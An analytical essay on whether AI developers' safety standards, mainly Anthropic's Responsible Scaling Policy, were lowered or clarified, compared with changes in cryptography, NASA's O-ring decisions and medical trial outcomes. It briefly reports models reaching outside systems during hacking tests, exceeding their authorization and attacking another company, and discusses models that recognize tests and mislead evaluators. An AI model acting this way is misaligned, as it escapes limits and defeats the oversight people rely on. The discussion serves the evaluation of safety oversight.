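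Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes another clause from version 2. Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without proper ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would also have to admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 footnote had ruled out much the same reasoning.

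In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before it reached the level below. In May, the same month it first put its third-level security standard into use, it decided that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that people who wanted help making a weapon were more likely to trick a model into giving it than to steal the model. That may be correct, but outsiders have most cause to be suspicious when a company narrows a requirement just as it has to meet it.

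Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For the first 29 months, the assurance that Anthropic required of itself became less specific, while its central promise to stop stayed roughly the same.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic withdrew that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and replaced it with two narrower promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, such as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

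| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic should be able to show | That it has the protections its tests call for | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained |
| When it promises to stop if it can't | Whenever its protections fall behind | When it has a significant lead, or when all its main rivals have strong safety measures and it has not matched them |
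| Danger from rivals' models | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Can help to justify going ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
| Examples of catastrophe | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Threats to human existence, or the destabilization of global systems |
| Who can amend the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |

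Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company kept its more ambitious requirements as recommendations for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a voluntary framework whose shortcomings it had learned about over more than two years.

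Most of this is a change in what Anthropic promises. The company still publishes a view of what safety would take. For the most capable models, it recommends very high standards of evidence and careful thought about whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence.

However, some of the standard's wording also changed, and the newer wording is less demanding. An AI-caused disaster that killed 5,000 people was clearly a catastrophe under the 2023 definition, but it may not be one under the 2026 definition. The 2023 sketch for the fourth level also included a case that models would not *attempt* to undermine safety measures. The 2026 recommendation is for an argument that they will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model that tried to sabotage its overseers and failed would count against the first claim, but not necessarily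 against the second. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 wording was only an early guess.

Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three times in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four times in the next five months, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July 2026.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the rewrite. He says he never expected such a policy to make a company pause alone. He wanted the policies to push companies to work urgently on protections, to give governments practices they could turn into law, and to spread agreement about the risks. He accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

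The policies did achieve some of this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons, because many teams had to cooperate on a goal the company had publicly announced.

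Karnofsky thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The next goal was to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, and Anthropic's leaders thought they might need that level of security within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach it in that time without pausing, possibly for years. He found that an impossible goal produced less urgency than a hard one.

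Karnofsky also argues that strict consequences can bias the measurements that trigger them. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force the company to stop, everyone involved has a reason not to find it. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments. This is a serious objection to any standard that a company both sets and applies. But removing the pause requirement removes only one source of pressure, because Anthropic still earns more if it concludes that its models are safe to release.

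His other main argument concerns what he calls a grey zone, in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic adopted its third-level protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing alone then would look like it was raising a false alarm, and might make governments less willing to act.

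Karnofsky is probably right that the grey zone is large, but that makes the change more important. The rules "stop unless you can show the risk is low" and "continue unless someone shows the risk is high" lead to the same decision whenever the evidence is clear. They differ only in the grey zone, where he expects Anthropic to be for a long time. In Version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to follow the first rule, but it does not adopt the second outright, since it must still explain why the benefits justify the risks.

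### Who decides whether an argument is strong

Mowshowitz's main objection, in his second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concerns who decides whether a company has made a strong argument. He writes, "Presumably Anthropic decides whether Anthropic made a strong argument." He argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always find an argument that convinces it. He adds that even someone who trusts Anthropic to judge fairly may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same.

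The policy largely confirms his reading. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the danger from rivals. Mowshowitz points out that risk reports appear every three to six months and that Anthropic doesn't have to finish one before a release. He also notes that the table of promises leaves out the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong rival with worse safety measures. Nothing in the table would then require a delay.

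Anthropic did add outside review of some risk reports, which the 2023 version had only sketched for a later level. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, which could embarrass Anthropic, but they have no power to stop it. They must not have a financial interest in the company, and it should choose people whose reputation does not depend on pleasing it.

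People also dispute whether Anthropic broke its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who once scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger later said he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would stay the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. Drake Thomas, another employee, preferred version 3.0 but conceded that the early text and his colleagues' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

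Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company to account for making the promise. Dalrymple, who had argued for mathematical guarantees of safety, also defended the change. He thought voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024 as first steps towards an international agreement, but that by 2026 no such agreement was plausible.

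Anthropic did at least announce the change openly, as Ngo had asked companies to do when they change their minds, and it did so before a dangerous model forced it to choose. Mowshowitz gave it credit for that, and promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long pause that requires an important sacrifice.

### What stopped work in 2026

Yudkowsky wrote in response to version 3.0 that, as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later always break the promise when the time comes. The one exception he gave was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind in return for an ethics board at Google. Within months of Yudkowsky's comment, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their most valuable work.

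In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test of its hacking abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening its controls and rewriting its safety rules at the same time. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, then paused other training and use of its most capable models in September after further incidents. In an August post about its own incidents, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

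The August pauses look more like reactions to embarrassing events than applications of a written standard. A pause under a written standard should begin when a model crosses a stated threshold, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and end when a required protection is in place. OpenAI was still rewriting the rules it might have been following. Neither promise to delay in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mentions incidents, so Anthropic seems to have paused work that the policy did not require it to pause.

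The written rules may still have contributed. OpenAI's framework already had a "critical" level for hacking ability, and the company was tightening its controls as its models approached that level. An agreed threshold can also give employees a reason to object that their managers will recognize, even if nobody cites it when announcing the pause. An embarrassing event is also often good evidence. When a model gets out of an environment that its developers believed was sealed, they learn that part of their safety argument was false, which gives them a reason beyond saving face to stop and fix it.

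At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization in internal tests. This is the best evidence that test results can stop a release. OpenAI acted on an alignment result before the public had the model, which is the purpose of a success standard. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer, and outsiders can't tell whether the same test result would have stopped the release if they hadn't.

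The two companies dropped or failed to fulfil promises that would have been expensive to keep, and then accepted expensive delays that they had not specifically promised. Mowshowitz had expected something like this. He had more hope that a company would take a stand on a problem it already faced than that it would keep a promise to take one later. None of the pauses comes close to the long, expensive one that would make him admit he was wrong about Anthropic.

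Stopping after an incident works only if people survive the incident and notice it. A threshold set in advance could in principle stop a developer before an unrecoverable failure. Anthropic's withdrawal of its 2023 promise therefore matters, even though the company has since paused without it.

Both companies now say that someone else should enforce the standard. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law could bind a developer even when its rivals were racing ahead, because it would bind them too. It would also prevent companies from rewriting the requirement in the month it came due.

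## How other fields changed their standards, and the tests this suggests

Cryptographers, spaceflight engineers and medical researchers have also changed their standards while working to meet them. The change made cryptography much more useful, but a change at NASA contributed to the deaths of seven astronauts. We now know how these changes turned out, so we can look for signs that would have distinguished the good changes from the bad ones at the time.

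### A weaker standard for secrecy

In 1949, the American mathematician Claude Shannon published an exact definition of perfect secrecy. A cipher is perfectly secret if an attacker who intercepts an encrypted message c learns nothing new about the original message m:

P(m | c) = P(m)

Suppose a general will send either "attack" or "defend", and the enemy thinks there is a 70% chance of "attack". After intercepting the encrypted message, the enemy should still think 70%, even with unlimited time and computing power. A cipher can achieve this by combining each letter with a random letter from a secret key used only once. One key would turn the encrypted message back into "attack", another would turn it into "defend", and both keys are equally likely.

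Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Someone who wants to send a gigabyte of data must therefore first share about a gigabyte of secret key.

Later cryptographers settled for security against attackers with limited computing power. In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined this precisely. In one version of their definition, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it was. The cipher is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than a blind guess, which is right half the time. To count as unnoticeable, the attacker's advantage must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length as the key gets longer.

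This standard is lower than Shannon's, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Under the lower standard, people could protect many long messages with one short key. They could also use public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret. Public-key encryption can never be perfectly secret, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could encrypt every possible message in every possible way and look for a match.

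Cryptographers demanded less, but they said exactly what they had given up. They still use "perfect secrecy" only for Shannon's standard, which anyone willing to handle the long keys can still meet. They later made the new standard stricter by considering attackers who can get messages of their choice decrypted, as in the trick that broke Rabin's encryption. The new standard depends on assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. A large enough quantum computer would break some widely used ciphers, but people can at least see from the definition which assumption to watch.

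### How NASA came to accept damage

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built from steel sections, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights showed that it did, both increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

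The shuttle's rings were never supposed to erode, but on its second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one by 0.053 inches. By 1984, Thiokol had calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches gone, a margin of about 5%. Erosion was therefore recorded in NASA's problem-tracking system as "not a constraint to future launches".

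In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to how officials described such margins. After one flight, the erosion was a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. Although the bridge is still standing, its design has failed and it has no safety factor.

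He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttle's record could not settle the disagreement, because even at the engineers' figure there was about a 79% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last would return safely.

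For the Space Shuttle's main engines, NASA changed even the meaning of "failure". A part was originally supposed to fly for a given time only if two samples had each run for twice that time without failing, and US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked, NASA set the limit at the shortest running time after which it had found a crack, rather than half that time. It then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and Feynman wrote that "with this definition" "no engine has yet failed."

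NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found when she studied the Challenger disaster. She had expected to find reckless managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, which describes her research. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why each decision made sense to the people involved. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, so the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

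NASA's engineers were learning about the O-rings during those years, so the change probably felt to them like clarification. But they used what they had learned to accept more erosion before they understood its cause. Feynman pointed out that their erosion formula came from fitting a curve to data, and that some measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

### Outcomes that change after the data are in

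Medical researchers are supposed to choose which outcomes to measure before a trial starts, such as how many patients die within a year. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever looked best. By the usual statistical test, a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one outcome. With 12 independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to affect at least one is about 46%.

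*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. It compared the outcomes reported in each paper with those the researchers had specified before the trial began.

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with discrepancies that needed a correction | 58 of 67 |
| Main outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
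| Secondary outcomes reported | 451 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

Goldacre and colleagues did not judge why researchers had changed an outcome or whether the change made the treatment look better, so these figures do not measure dishonesty. They also counted a change as correct reporting if the paper declared it. They followed this rule themselves, declaring that they had added two outcomes at the end of their study.

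Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* thought the project was too rigid. They wrote that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong, and that choosing them in advance is not "an altar at which to worship". They were right that researchers can learn something during a trial that justifies changing the outcomes. But the reporting guidelines already allow such changes if the paper declares and explains them, and the papers declared only about 14% of their new outcomes.

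### Five tests

In all three fields, people ended up working to a different standard from the one they started with. The fields differed in whether people admitted the change, what they did about the dangers that had motivated the old standard, and who could check. These differences suggest five tests for a change in the standard for alignment.

| Test | Result that favours "lowered" | Result that favours "clarified" |
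|---|---|---|
| Do present systems meet the earlier standard as written? | They fail it, and people still claim success at the original aim | They meet it, or people say that they don't and give the new aim its own name |
| Are the failures it was meant to exclude still covered? | Some have disappeared without explanation | Each is covered, shown to be irrelevant, or openly left to someone else |
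| Was the new standard published before the results it judges? | It appeared after its author saw the results, and happens to fit them | It appeared first, or its author declared and explained the change |
| Has it ever forbidden something its author wanted? | The author makes an exception whenever it would be costly | It has stopped something valuable for a reason written in advance |
| Does someone independent judge it? | The author is the only judge, or controls what reviewers see | Outsiders with their own evidence reach the same verdict |

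The first three tests also apply to pessimists. If present systems met an old standard and its author then asked for more without admitting it, the author raised the standard.

### Old texts and old failures

Comparing present systems with an earlier standard requires a fair trial of the systems and a dated text that says what would count as success. The text should be one its author offered as a requirement. For example, a story about a household robot that breaks vases may illustrate a problem without implying that a careful robot would solve it.

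The answer can depend on which text is used as the original standard. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes, all from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. MIRI used a broad and a narrow meaning of "aligned" at the same time, so a critic could cite the broad one and a defender the narrow one. An evaluator could avoid this problem by choosing the texts before examining the systems and reporting the result for every text.

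A system's failure to meet the earlier standard is also weak evidence, by itself, that the standard was lowered. Most modern ciphers fail Shannon's standard of perfect secrecy, but that doesn't suggest their designers are hiding anything. A system can also pass for the wrong reason, such as being too weak to do harm.

Checking whether a new standard still covers the old failures requires a list of the dangers named in the earlier texts and an account of what happened to each. Cryptographers stopped guarding against attackers with unlimited computing power because nobody has it, which other people can check. A reason such as "the market no longer allows it" would explain why a developer stopped guarding against a danger, but it wouldn't make the danger any smaller.

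This test can mislead when a standard still lists a danger but no longer requires protection against it. In December 1982, NASA's managers accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. This was a clarification, because the old classification had wrongly assumed a backup. But NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 officials waived the rule and kept flying with the same joint. An auditor should therefore check what people must do about each danger, as well as whether the standard mentions it.

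### Standards set in advance

Dated versions of a standard, with a list of changes, usually show when each requirement appeared. It is harder to find out when the author first saw the results. An AI company knows how its model did in internal tests well before the public does, so it could have written a standard to fit those results even if it published the standard before releasing the model.

A standard set late can still be legitimate. Goldwasser and Micali published their definition of security together with a cipher that met it, but anyone could then apply the definition to other ciphers. Setting a standard early doesn't guarantee that it is demanding, since a company can announce a very easy one years ahead.

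Critics can also set standards in advance. When Bensinger asked Nate Soares of MIRI what alignment results would impress him, Soares said he would find a "specific, comprehensive understanding of models" relatively impressive. Researchers could demonstrate it by precisely predicting the capabilities and quirks of the next generation of models before running it. He would also be impressed by a simple theory of "aimable cognition", roughly an account of how to point a mind at a chosen goal, though he mostly didn't expect anyone to have time to produce one.

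Bensinger's paraphrase of Soares's views gives an example of the kind of understanding Soares means. Neel Nanda worked out how a small neural network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If nobody had known that method before, people would have learned a new way to add. Soares thinks researchers have nothing comparable for most of what large models do.

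Someone could turn his criterion into a trial. Before a company trained a new model, researchers would give their predictions to an outsider, who would later compare them with the model's behaviour. Predicting a slightly higher score on a coding test would prove little, because anyone can extend a trend. Naming an easy task that the model will fail, and explaining why, would be much more impressive.

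This gives Soares's opponents a fair way to surprise him, but he could still remain unconvinced because he didn't say how many predictions he would want or how precise they should be. He expected much of the research on models' inner workings to strike him as fake, shallow or far short of what he would consider hopeful. He also warned that understanding those workings might help people build more capable models before it helped with alignment. Most importantly, his criterion concerns assurance, so researchers could meet it by correctly predicting that the next model would deceive its users. That would be valuable to know, but it would hardly count as alignment.

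### Refusals and independent judges

In July 1985, after inspectors found that gas had got past a main O-ring seal and damaged its backup, NASA imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to stop flights until the problem was under control. It never delayed a flight. The Presidential Commission found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, regularly waived it. That December, Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on O-ring erosion, although engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why he wanted the file closed, the Thiokol manager who had drafted the request told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's last launch, an entry Mulloy called an error.

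However, Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems that clearly threatened to destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. It was much less willing to stop for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. A record of stopping for obvious dangers may therefore be weak evidence of how people will treat uncertain ones.

To judge whether a standard has ever forbidden anything, outsiders need records of what its author wanted to do before applying it. They also need to know why a company stops any work, since it might do so to limit bad publicity, for example after the incidents of 2026. Even complete records can mislead, because a good standard may never visibly stop anything if people design their systems to meet it, and a company can publicly give up something it never much wanted.

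Feynman found a good model of independent judgment inside NASA. A separate group tested the shuttle's software the way a hostile customer would, and treated any error as very serious. It had found only about six errors in the program's history. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the program.

Other reviews at NASA looked independent but mostly weren't. Before each launch, the agency held a formal, adversarial review open to all, but Vaughan found that the reviewers depended on the project teams for their engineering analysis and ended up ratifying the decision to fly. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it visited infrequently and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers considered serious.

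After Challenger, the commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff at the agency's centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. In 2003, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and another seven astronauts died. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept the strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion.

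Anyone assessing a reviewer of AI systems should therefore ask who pays the reviewer, whether the reviewer can run tests of their own, and what happened the last time the reviewer disagreed with the developer. Goldacre and colleagues had independent evidence, but the journals decided whether readers would see their letters. An independent critic may also have a stake in the answer, for example after years of publicly predicting failure.

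### When the system under test can mislead

An AI might try to pass its tests, unlike an O-ring, a drug or a cipher. At NASA, people misled each other and themselves about the O-rings, but the O-rings had no aims. Cryptographers do face an intelligent opponent, but it is the attacker rather than the cipher they are testing. Their definitions of security also cover every possible attacker within a stated limit, while a test of an AI covers only the situations the testers thought to create.

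A model that recognizes tests could therefore seem to meet an earlier standard and fool both its developer and an independent evaluator. Soares's criterion has this weakness too, since researchers might correctly predict how a model will act in tests and still be wrong about what it will do elsewhere.

Publishing a standard in advance makes it harder for people to change it later, but it also creates a problem that medicine doesn't have, because a model may learn from the published text what its examiners are looking for. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had replaced them. Even then, a model might recognize the test in other ways.

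NASA also had years of physical warnings, because it recovered most boosters from the sea and engineers could measure how deeply the gas had burned each ring. A model that hid its aims might give no such warning before it acted. Publication dates and records of refusals don't depend on the model's honesty, so they remain useful for judging whether and how people changed a standard, even when nobody can be sure how well a model meets it.
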